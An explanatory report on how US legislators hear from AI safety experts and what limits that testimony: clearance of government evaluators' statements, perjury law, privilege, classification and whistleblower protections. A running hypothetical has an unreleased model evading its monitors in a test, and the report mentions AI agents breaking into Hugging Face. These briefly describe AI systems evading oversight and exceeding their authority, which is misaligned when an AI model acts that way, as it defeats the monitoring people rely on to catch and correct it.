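# Constraints on AI safety experts' testimony before legislators

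## How legislators hear from AI safety experts

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Legislators who write laws on the subject rarely do this work themselves, so they depend on specialists. Much of what they most need to know concerns AI models that outsiders cannot examine because the companies that built them have not released them. In the United States, the specialists speak mainly to committees of Congress, which gather evidence and draft bills, though city councils have begun to call them too.

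Expert testimony matters more because legislators disagree about whether the danger is real. In September 2026, after repeated warnings from people inside the industry, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called fears that AI might wipe out humanity overstated. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), while Senator Maria Cantwell asked for strong federal standards and independent testing. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democrats who promise many subpoenas (legal orders to appear or hand over documents) and want to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

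### The forms of evidence

Hearings are the main formal way committees collect information (Carr, *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, 2006). At a public hearing, each witness usually gets a few minutes for an opening statement, and then members take turns asking questions. Everything the witness says goes into the committee's record, which makes it testimony even if the witness is not under oath. Many committees let the chair decide whether to swear in witnesses, and most statements that committees receive are unsworn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026).

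Witnesses often submit a longer written statement as well. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast the course of AI at OpenAI, spoke for five minutes and filed a fuller text (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The written testimony in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an open-source AI company, and similar patterns across the industry. A written statement can include numbers and qualifications that would not fit in five minutes. A superior or a lawyer also has time to edit it.

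After a hearing, members can send written follow-up questions, known in Congress as "questions for the record", to clarify vague spoken answers. But the replies come later and in writing, and lawyers for an agency or company may have drafted most of them.

A briefing is an off-the-record or closed meeting. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders planned one for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. People may speak more frankly there, but absent senators have nothing to read afterwards, and nobody can later hold speakers to their exact words. A closed committee session, by contrast, is a formal hearing without the public, and the committee can normally release the testimony by majority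 vote.

Committee staff also telephone people, interview them and ask for documents. The Congressional Research Service calls these informal contacts the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Some committees can take a deposition, which is an interview under oath with a transcript or recording. A committee lawyer may conduct it in private with no legislator present.

Legislators also seek information by letter. On 9 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee that heard Kokotajlo and Painter, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. He asked 16 questions, requested company records by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The hearing took place the day before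 that deadline. A letter alone does not compel a reply, but a committee that gets too little information can issue a subpoena. The Supreme Court explained the need for compulsion in 1927, observing that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

### Five kinds of expert

The government evaluator tests AI models for the state. In the United States, this person works at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that has also been called the AI Safety Institute and CAISI. Its staff evaluate the safety and capabilities of advanced models. The centre also has a part in the government's plans for testing models before release, so an evaluator there may know about several companies' models before the public does. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, but Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill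 to write the centre into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year.

Superiors in the Commerce Department can give the evaluator orders, and so can the White House above them. White House supervision has become more direct. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) noted, which leaves legislators more dependent on what its staff can tell them. The person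 who answers for the centre may not be someone who tests models. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios took the questions about its resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

When a company chooses someone to testify for it, the choice affects how much the witness knows. When the New York City Council questioned four AI companies on 5 October 2026, Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent people from policy posts (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'*, 2026). A company can brief its witness, read the statement in advance and say which subjects to avoid. It can also, without any bad intent, send someone who was not involved in the events legislators ask about. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer,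 was asked at the hearing about researchers the company had dismissed. She said that she had played no part in the decision and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

An employed researcher speaks in a personal capacity while still working for the company. Of the five, this researcher is the most likely to have run the test, read the logs and heard colleagues argue about what to do next, though perhaps in only one part of the company. Managers can give the researcher orders, and a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing specified confidential information, may already prohibit discussing the subject. The researcher's views may reach legislators second-hand. At the September hearing, Kokotajlo read out part of a public statement on AI risk by Dan Selsam,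 whom he introduced as a prominent OpenAI researcher.

Former employees know what the company was like up to the day they left, and that knowledge soon goes out of date because the field changes quickly. Their old employer can no longer give them orders, but contractual promises can outlast the job. Kokotajlo told the senators that he had resigned partly because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly to "speak more freely". Five days later he testified again, before the New York council, with Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind.

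Outside evaluators and academics make up the last kind. Painter is president of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Academics can draw on published research and experiments on publicly available models. Outside evaluators may know more, because some AI companies let them work inside the company as embedded assessors under an agreement. The company doesn't employ these assessors, but it decides on their access and writes or negotiates the terms.

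A witness is independent if the body whose conduct is in question does not direct them, so the same person can be independent on one question and not on another. A CAISSI evaluator, for example, is independent of OpenAI but not of the administration.

### A test case

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model using monitors, which are programs or people that watch what the model does and raise an alarm when it breaks a rule. In one test the model breaks a rule, the monitors miss it, and the staff discover it only afterwards. The company publishes nothing. Some months later a committee asks, "Has any AI model ever evaded the systems that monitor it?"

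Five people know that the answer is yes. A CAISI evaluator saw the result while testing the model before release. The company's head of policy, who speaks for it at hearings, read a summary. The researcher who ran the test still works at the company, and a colleague who saw the data has resigned. The fifth is an outside evaluator whom the company allowed to check its safety work.

At the New York hearing, the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to put a number on the risk of catastrophe, and none did. Dwyer said, "I don't know", which may well have been honest, since experts disagree widely about that number. The case of the monitors is deliberately simpler. Five people know whether the event happened, so scientific uncertainty cannot excuse silence about it. Which of them will tell the committee, by which route, and what holds the others back?

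### Refusal, omission, softened wording and falsehood

A witness can keep the truth from the committee by refusing to answer. In January 2026, House members pressed Kratsios on federal agencies' use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He said he had no personal involvement in that procurement and declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the president or the Justice Department (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). A refusal does the least damage of the four, because everyone in the room can see that the question went unanswered, and it misleads only listeners who take it for a "no".

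Omission is harder to notice. When asked about the monitors, the witness describes at length how many there are and how often they catch a fault, but leaves out the test. A witness who softens the wording does mention the test, but as "some edge cases in early testing that helped us improve our oversight tools". A witness who answers "No, never" has said something false.

Under section 1621 of the US federal criminal code, a witness commits perjury by willfully making a false statement under oath, on a material matter, that they do not believe to be true. The penalty is up to five years in prison. The statement counts as perjury only if enough members to take testimony (usually two in a House committee and one in a Senate committee) are present when the witness makes it. A lie told only to staff is not perjury unless the committee has the power to take depositions and has formally used it.

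Experts who lie without being under oath can still be prosecuted. Section 1001 makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement, spoken or written, in an investigation or review under a committee's authority. The maximum penalty is again five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the section appears to cover interviews with committee staff too. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the committee, whether or not it did. It is less clear how far the section covers an informal briefing convened by one senator, because the wording ties the offence to an investigation or review.

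Prosecutors must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false. This is hard to show for our head of policy, who read only a summary. If the summary said "minor monitoring issue, resolved", a "no" at the hearing may be an honest mistake. However, the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) cites courts that treat speakers as knowing a statement was false if they deliberately ignored the likelihood that it was false.

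Perjury law mostly does not cover softened wording, because of a Supreme Court ruling from January 1973. Samuel Bronston, a witness at a bankruptcy hearing, was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He had, but he answered, truthfully, that his company had once had one. The Court threw out his perjury conviction, holding that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury even if the witness means to evade, and that the remedy lies in the "questioner's acuity". Lower courts have refused to treat this as a general excuse, and some ambiguity in the question does not protect a false answer. But "our monitors have worked on every model we have released" would be literally true in the test case, and a committee member would have to notice the word "released" and ask again.

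Omissions are even harder to prosecute. Section 1001 forbids concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", but courts convict for concealment only where a law or regulation required the person to disclose that particular fact. One appeals court held that a federal employee's general ethical duty to report waste, fraud and corruption was not enough. A witness at a voluntary hearing seldom has such a specific duty, so saying nothing about the test will usually be lawful. The separate offence of obstructing a congressional inquiry also covers withholding information, but prosecutors must prove an improper purpose. Omissions are also harder to detect than lies, because the record contains no false statement to compare with the facts, and the committee may never learn that anything was left out.

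Perjury and false-statement laws do not apply to an open refusal. A witness may have a constitutional right to refuse, such as the right against self-incrimination. Otherwise, the consequences of refusing depend on whether the committee has issued a subpoena and can enforce it.

Congress cannot prosecute any of these crimes. A committee can refer a case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. This is awkward when the witness is a government evaluator rather than someone from a company, because a committee that thinks a CAISI official lied on instructions would be asking one part of the executive branch to prosecute an official from another.

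### Instruction and pressure

An expert who stays silent may be obeying an instruction or responding to pressure. An instruction comes from an identifiable person, who forbids a subject, cuts a paragraph from a written statement or tells a researcher not to meet committee staff. Pressure can keep experts silent without anyone forbidding them to speak, because they have something to lose. A researcher may hold shares in the company or hope for another job in a small industry, and an outside evaluator needs the company's permission to return next year.

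Committees need to distinguish instructions from pressure because the two leave different evidence and call for different remedies. An instruction usually produces an email or a marked-up draft, and a legislator can uncover it by asking, "Did anyone tell you not to discuss this?" A witness who is under pressure but has received no instruction can truthfully say no. A rule against gagging witnesses addresses instructions but does little for someone who fears retaliation for speaking, such as dismissal or demotion. Whistleblower statutes are meant to address that fear.

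Pressure can also silence people who were never threatened or punished, which is called a chilling effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in autumn 2026 that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. At the New York hearing, Dwyer said the company had strong internal policies to protect employees who report safety concerns, according to Dugan. Even if both accounts are accurate, a colleague who read about the dismissals might still keep quiet.

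Some cases fall between instruction and pressure. A non-disclosure agreement is an instruction that a person accepts in advance, often years before anyone knows what it will cover, and the prospect of a lawsuit then pressures them to comply. The White House request that CAISSI officials report to it informally is another such case. As described, it does not restrict what they may tell Congress, but it gives them a reason to consider how the White House will react to their next answer.

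## How governments control what their own AI evaluators say

Of the five people in the test case, the government evaluator answers to the longest chain of superiors. Before a US official testifies, the department and the White House normally review the written statement and can change it, a process called clearance. The main rule for clearance is Circular A-19, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget. The current text (OMB, 1979) long predates government testing of AI models and mostly concerns agencies' opinions on bills.

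### From invitation to hearing

A committee invites an agency to testify and sometimes asks for a particular person. Officials who testify on a bill do so "on behalf of the Administration", according to *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025). The department therefore has a reason to pick the witness itself, and perhaps to prefer a senior manager to the person who ran the test.

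The witness or colleagues draft a statement, and the agency's legislative-affairs office, which handles its dealings with Congress, sends the draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for review. The author may never meet the reviewers. In *Testimony by James Hansen*, Hansen described clearing Senate testimony on climate change while working for NASA in the 1980s. He had no direct contact with OMB, and the legislative-affairs office usually relayed messages between them.

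Circular A-19 requires the agency to submit its draft for review before sending it outside the executive branch, and asks it to allow at least five full working days. If the committee's letter lists specific questions, the agency should forward those too, so the reviewers know what members intend to ask. The agency should also avoid promising the committee a date that leaves too little time for review.

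OMB circulates the draft to White House offices and other interested agencies, collects their objections and settles disagreements, calling a meeting if necessary. It then gives the agency its "advice". For a bill, this ranges from "in accord with the program of the President", which means that he personally backs it, to "not in accord", which means that he might veto it. It is not obvious where the result of a safety test would fit on that scale.

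On paper, an agency can stand by its view of a bill when OMB disagrees, as long as it reconsiders and includes OMB's advice in full in its report to Congress. Witnesses usually leave that advice out of their testimony, so a committee often cannot tell whether OMB objected. Vought's memo describes a tighter process, in which OMB resolves any issues and makes sure that testimony will "comport with Administration policy and the President's Budget".

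It is less clear how much testimony these rules cover. Circular A-19 defines testimony as an agency's written official views on a pending bill, which does not include a plain account of what a model did in a test. But OMB (2019) told agencies that the circular covered "written testimony by Executive Branch officials before Congress", without mentioning bills. Vought's memo applies to testimony "discussing or involving legislation", and to written answers after a hearing and even informal talking points that give views on a bill. Separate OMB rules cover testimony about the budget. On any reading of these rules, a CAISI official would have to show OMB a written statement that the centre needs more money, or that Congress should make it permanent, before submitting it.

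The circular exempts agencies that a law specifically requires to send testimony to Congress without prior clearance. Congress could add CAISSI to these agencies, for instance through Representative Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law. Officials also need no clearance to help a committee draft a bill, but they must tell OMB about the request and say that the help does not commit the administration to a position. This gives CAISSI's staff a modest way to get technical knowledge into a bill, though not through testimony.

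Administrations of both parties clear agency testimony. Under President Biden, OMB (2021) asked agencies to submit their testimony for clearance, and its wording was almost the same as Vought's four years later.

### When a member asks for a personal view

At the hearing, the witness summarises the cleared statement and then takes questions, and nobody can clear the answers in advance. OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025), part of the government's budget rules, tells witnesses to give "frank and complete answers to all questions" and to avoid "volunteering personal opinions" that conflict with the president's programme or budget request.

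An official who gives a personal view because a member directly asked for it is not "volunteering" it, and the same rules call for a frank answer. The rules are stricter about money. If Obernolte asked a CAISSI official whether the centre's budget was enough, the official could describe the tests that the centre cannot afford to run. But the official could not reveal how much the centre had asked OMB for, and would be expected to explain that the president has to weigh the needs of the whole government. If the member asked for an opinion on the budget in writing, the reply would have to come through the head of the agency.

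A committee is more likely to get an evaluator's own words from spoken answers than from written ones, because written answers that touch on legislation go back to OMB for review.

### James Hansen's added paragraph

No public case yet shows reviewers altering an AI evaluator's testimony. There are two well-documented examples in climate science, from other parts of the government. Both involved scientists who had to give Congress information that was unwelcome to the administration at the time.

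In 1989 a Senate committee invited James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, to explain what climate models could and could not establish. He wrote in his draft testimony that some conclusions were very unlikely to change as the models improved, including that warming would intensify droughts at low and middle latitudes. On Friday 5 May, three days before the hearing, NASA headquarters sent him the changes that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had made to the draft. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen 2024) describes each change.

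OMB added a first-person paragraph in which Hansen would "stress" that his findings on drought, storms and temperature should be seen as estimates from evolving computer models and "not as reliable predictions". It also added a sentence saying that the relative contribution of natural processes and human activity "remains scientifically unknown". Hansen had said that many ways of slowing the growth of carbon dioxide would make economic sense anyway. OMB changed this to say that any such policy "should" make sense regardless of the greenhouse effect, which Hansen took to mean that the greenhouse effect alone could not justify acting.

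Hansen objected through NASA's legislative office, and OMB gave way on one phrase. A few years earlier, when he had objected to other edits, someone in that office had told him he could testify as a private citizen in his own words. He did so and suffered no consequences. In later House testimony, Hansen said that this time NASA told him to accept the changes or not testify.

Hansen accepted the changes to his testimony and sent a fax to Senator Al Gore, who was to chair the hearing, suggesting that Gore ask about the added paragraph. When Gore asked why he had directly contradicted himself, Hansen (1989), in *Climate Surprises*, answered that the Office of Management and Budget had added the paragraph in its review, that he had objected, and that he did not agree with it. Gore promised that any retribution would bring "the Congressional equivalent of World War III", and an administration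 spokesman said there would be none.

The transcript and Hansen's later accounts agree on the main facts, though he is the chief source for what happened behind the scenes. He also weakened the story a little by admitting that some other scientists agreed with OMB's edits, and that he considered the sentence about natural processes scientifically correct once OMB had narrowed it, though he would not have written it. Exposing the edits also meant that the evening news led with the censorship and reported little of the science.

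Hansen told the senators that he did not object to review of policy statements, only to "being forced to alter the science". The distinction is useful, but reviewers can alter the science without appearing to. The added paragraph left the data unchanged but made the witness seem less confident in them, and a caveat of that kind can pass for ordinary scientific caution.

### Rod Schoonover's missing statement

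In June 2019 Rod Schoonover, a senior analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, was due to testify to the House intelligence committee about climate change and national security. The White House kept his entire written statement out of the record. The 12-page draft gave the scientific evidence for warming and then described security problems that might follow, such as instability caused by water shortages. Schoonover (2019) noted in *Statement for the Record* that the intelligence agencies do not advocate policies on climate or anything else.

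Officials in the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, the Office of Management and Budget and the National Security Council objected to parts of the document, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The council's reviewer commented on almost every page, using phrases such as "junk science" and "climate alarm propaganda". Two people familiar with the document attributed those comments to William Happer, a physicist on the council who rejected the scientific consensus on climate change, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported.

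The legislative affairs office wanted the largest cut, five pages of science, and wrote in the margin that sections not directly addressing the topic of the hearing should be removed. On 4 June, the day before the hearing, Daniel Greenwood of that office gave a different reason for the final refusal. He wrote in an email that the statement "focuses heavily on the science" and reflected neither the agreed position of the intelligence agencies nor the administration's, so "there is no way this can be cleared ahead of the hearing".

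The bureau would not make the changes. The White House let Schoonover speak but blocked the written statement. Eilperin and Dennis (2019) reported that the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, demanded documents from the intelligence agencies. Reporters had already obtained the marked-up draft. Schoonover resigned on 12 July and said later that month that the White House had blocked the testimony "because of its content of science", according to Eos.

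Norman Ornstein of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative policy group, said at the time that the White House commonly vetted testimony to make sure it did not contradict policy, but that he had never heard of it deleting basic facts. He also said the written statement mattered even though the committee could hear the witness in person, because listeners might take a spoken presentation for one person's view, while a written statement more formally represents the department.

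The reviewers did not stop either scientist from answering questions. Legislators found out about the edits because Hansen sent a fax and Schoonover's bureau refused to accept the changes. If the agency had agreed to the cuts and the scientist had kept quiet, the committee would have received the edited statement without knowing it had been altered. Two cases that became public cannot show how often reviewers alter scientific testimony.

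### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. In April the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the administration asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had previously worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over and left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that Arvind Raman would become acting director. Raman also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's much larger parent agency.

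CNA reported a senior Commerce Department official's claim that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to co-manage the centre about six months before October. If that is right, Kratsios was already one of its managers when he answered the House's questions about its resources in July.

In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. By November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre that still had no permanent leader and still published nothing, with no official explanation. Members who have not read a report can ask its author about a particular result only if they guess that the result exists.

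In the autumn the centre took its present name, which uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The October report of officials moving to the White House followed, and on 8 November AP published its account of the request for informal reporting.

AP relied on two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Their fear is some evidence of how people close to the centre see its position, but it does not show that anyone has suffered repercussions. AP did not establish whether, under the informal reporting, the White House sees test results before the Commerce Department does, edits reports or has a say in who testifies. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions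 about the centre. The October report relied on an unnamed White House official, so two separate sets of sources describe the same movement towards the White House, though not the same arrangement.

No public evidence so far shows that anyone ordered a CAISSI witness to stay silent. AP reported no such order. It also described no hearing in 2025 or 2026 at which a CAISSI evaluator testified, so it is hard to judge how reviewers would treat such a witness.

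### Whether closeness to the White House helps

One argument for clearance is that voters choose a president, the president answers for what the executive branch does, and Congress needs to know that branch's position. If an evaluator told one committee that the government wanted compulsory testing while the commerce secretary told another that it did not, legislators would be worse informed. Vought's memo describes presenting a single position as speaking "with one voice". Clearance can also improve accuracy, since other agencies may catch a mistake or know something the author does not. Hansen and Ornstein both accepted this much.

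The argument for letting governments control their evaluators' testimony is weaker for facts than for policy, because an administration can decide whether it favours compulsory testing but not whether a model evaded its monitors. A reviewer who knows of an error should correct it, but disliking a result is not a comparable reason to change it. The committee sees only the final text, so it cannot tell whether a reviewer corrected an error or altered an unwelcome result.

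Defenders of the new arrangement at CAISI argue that it could give the centre more influence. The centre has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and some people told AP that bringing its officials closer to Trump could raise its standing and perhaps its funding. The White House official quoted in October said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's AI decisions. An evaluator who works beside the people making those decisions may be able to warn them before a company releases a model, whereas a warning to Congress could take months to have any effect.

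Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's chief technology officer showed the administration framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

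Both sides could be right, because the centre could gain influence inside the executive branch while legislators learn less from it. A larger budget would not make up for that loss to Congress. The 2019 case also suggests a risk that the critics quoted by AP did not mention. Schoonover's bureau could refuse the White House's edits because it belonged to another department, with its own managers. Evaluators whose managers work in the White House would have no one outside it to refuse edits on their behalf. Funding adds to the pressure. Hansen said that people at NASA headquarters believed the agency had to "play ball" with OMB to do well in its annual funding, and a centre as small as CAISSI has less to fall back on than NASA did if its funding is cut.

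### The British rule

British civil servants follow Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, after the official who wrote the 1980 version. The rules cover evidence to select committees, which examine the work of government departments. Civil servants give this evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. They should be as helpful as they can, but should keep to facts and explanations of policy and avoid giving personal opinions on its merits. A committee may ask for a named official and ministers should normally agree, but the minister makes the final decision and may send someone else. Parliament has never approved the rules, and committees do not accept that the rules bind them.

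The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the rules apply to its civil servants. In May 2024 the House of Commons committee that examines the department complained that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked ministers to identify these models and any company that had refused access, although the institute's staff were the people most likely to know.

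In Britain, it is at least clear who is responsible for an evasive answer, because the minister sits in Parliament and can be held to account there. In the United States, a statement goes out under the witness's name even when someone at OMB wrote a paragraph of it, as happened with Hansen.

### The evaluator in the test case

When the committee in the test case invites the centre to testify, the Commerce Department may well send the acting director or another senior official. That person may have seen a summary or nothing, and could truthfully answer "not that I am aware of". Committee members could not look up the result in a published evaluation.

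If the department sends the evaluator instead, the draft statement might include the sentence, "In one test before release, a model evaded its monitors." A reviewer could cut it as off topic, as legislative affairs tried to do with Schoonover's science. Or the reviewer could keep it and add, in the evaluator's voice, that such tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. This caveat would be harder to challenge than the one OMB gave Hansen, because methods for testing AI agents are immature. Sayash Kapoor, who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that checking an agent's final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way. Committee members would struggle to tell whether the caveat was the evaluator's own or had been imposed by a reviewer.

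Spoken questions give the committee its best chance of learning what the evaluator knows. "Has any AI model ever evaded the systems that monitor it?" is a factual question, and OMB's rules call for a frank and complete answer. The clearance process gives the evaluator no reason to withhold a "yes". Classification, executive privilege or a company's trade secrets might, but federal employees also have a legal right to inform Congress, which favours answering. A member could then ask whether anyone outside the centre had changed the written statement, and what the earlier draft had said about monitors.

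Gore knew to ask Hansen about the added paragraph because Hansen had alerted him by fax. An evaluator at CAISI would need more courage to do that now, because one director left within days, the next left after three months, and evaluators may soon report to managers in the White House.

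## What a government may keep secret and what its staff may still disclose

An evaluator may be willing to answer a committee's question, but a superior may say the answer is secret. US officials withhold information from Congress mainly on the grounds that it is classified, is a company's trade secret, or would reveal the president's communications with advisers or an agency's internal deliberations. People often call all of this "executive privilege", but the term properly covers only presidential communications and agency deliberations. Even when an agency may lawfully keep a document from a committee, it may have no right to punish the employee who describes what is in it, because separate laws protect federal staff who speak to Congress.

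### Presidential communications

The Supreme Court recognised the presidential communications privilege in 1974, in the Watergate case *United States v. Nixon*, although it still ordered the president to hand over his tapes. The privilege is meant to let advisers speak frankly. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington held that it covers the president, White House advisers with broad responsibility for advising him on the matter, and those advisers' staff. It protects whole documents that these people wrote, or asked for and received, including the facts in them. It does not cover messages between officials within a department.

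CAISI's move towards the White House could therefore affect what Congress can get. A test result in the Commerce Department's files is not a presidential communication. But if a White House adviser asks the centre for a report on that test in order to advise the president, government lawyers could claim that the report is privileged as a presidential communication. The privilege would still not cover the original test logs, so a committee would do better to ask for those.

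Only the president can claim the privilege against Congress. A memo that President Reagan issued in 1982, which later administrations have largely followed, requires agencies to get the president's specific authorisation before invoking it. Officials often decline to answer so that the president can claim it later, and he may never do so. A member can test such a refusal by asking whether the president has claimed privilege. If he has, the committee can negotiate, issue a subpoena or sue. A suit is hard to win, because the same appeals court ruled in 1974 that the Senate Watergate committee had to show that the tapes it sought were "demonstrably critical" to its work, and the committee lost.

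### Agency deliberations

The deliberative process privilege protects opinions, drafts and recommendations that officials exchange before an agency makes a decision. It covers much lower-ranking officials than the privilege for presidential communications does, but it is much weaker. Courts usually require agencies to release facts that can be separated from the advice, and override the privilege when the need for the material is great enough or there is reason to suspect misconduct.

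In court, the head of an agency normally claims the deliberative process privilege. In disputes with Congress, the executive branch treats it as a form of executive privilege that the president must assert, though agencies often withhold drafts without any formal claim. Many committees reply that judges developed the privilege for lawsuits and that it does not bind Congress.

In 2011, a House committee subpoenaed Justice Department documents about Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents had let guns reach Mexican traffickers. President Obama claimed executive privilege in 2012. A district judge accepted that the privilege could apply against Congress, but in January 2016 she ordered the department to hand over many of the documents, largely because the government had already made their substance public. Her order came more than four years after the subpoena. After a delay like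 that, a CAISI evaluation would probably describe a model that its maker had long since replaced.

For CAISSI, the privilege might cover an email in which staff argue about whether to publish an evaluation, but it should not cover the fact that a model evaded its monitors.

### Classified information

Classification rests on the president's constitutional authority over national security and on executive orders, mainly Executive Order 13526 of 2009. The president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order's categories include weapons of mass destruction and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, or to prevent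 embarrassment.

Classification keeps information from the public far more effectively than from Congress. Members' office entitles them to receive classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one. A committee can hear the evidence in a closed session in a secure room. However, the executive decides which members need to know, and may brief only a few leaders. A committee can press for wider access or ask the agency to declassify a summary, but judges rarely question the classification itself.

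An evaluator can also contest a marking. The 2009 order encourages people with authorised access to challenge a marking they believe is improper, bars retribution for doing so, and lets them appeal to a panel outside their agency. This takes time, but the evaluator does not have to disclose anything to an outsider.

### Trade secrets in an agency's files

Companies give CAISSI access to unreleased models, and some of what the centre learns could help competitors. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such information unless the law authorises it. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers a company's "processes" and "operations" as well as trade secrets in the narrow sense, so an agency lawyer could argue that it applies to a failure of the company's monitors.

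Agencies may cite the confidentiality of a company's information as a reason to withhold it, often at the company's request, but this is a weak ground against a congressional committee. In the 1970s and in 1980, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give companies' confidential records to committees that officially requested them, and it presumed that the committees would handle the records responsibly. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public but explicitly does not authorize them to withhold information from Congress.

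A practical argument for confidentiality is stronger. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). A company that saw its test results read out in the Senate might share less next time. If Congress made testing compulsory, companies could no longer respond this way.

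### Laws that protect staff who speak to Congress

In 1909 President Taft ordered federal employees not to answer requests for information from Congress except through the heads of their departments or with their permission. Congress responded with the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912. The surviving provision, 5 U.S.C. 7211, provides that the right of federal employees to petition Congress and to give information to either chamber, a committee or a member "may not be interfered with or denied". The text makes no exception for information that a superior would rather keep private, and it does not distinguish between employees speaking officially and personally. But it sets no penalty for interference and gives employees no way to complain.

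The same 1912 act also made it harder to dismiss employees for speaking. A department had to give an employee written reasons before dismissal and a chance to respond. The Office of Personnel Management's rule *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) says that the Civil Service Commission, which then oversaw federal employment, described the aim as preventing "removals upon secret charges".

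The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and its later amendments supply most of the machinery that section 7211 lacks. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the act covers most federal civil servants and generally allows three years to file a claim. Section 2302(b)(8) forbids retaliation against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be evidence of any of the following:

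- a violation of law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

How much the law protects a disclosure depends on who receives it. A disclosure to the press or the public loses protection if a statute specifically forbids it or if an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. Neither exception applies to disclosures to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a department, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. A separate clause covers disclosures to Congress. It protects all unclassified information about these kinds of wrongdoing, but protects classified information only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods.

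A 2012 amendment protects employees who disclose efforts to distort or suppress research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship breaks the law or causes one of the other listed harms. To be protected, an evaluator who disclosed a misleading caveat in cleared testimony would have to show more than that the caveat was scientifically wrong.

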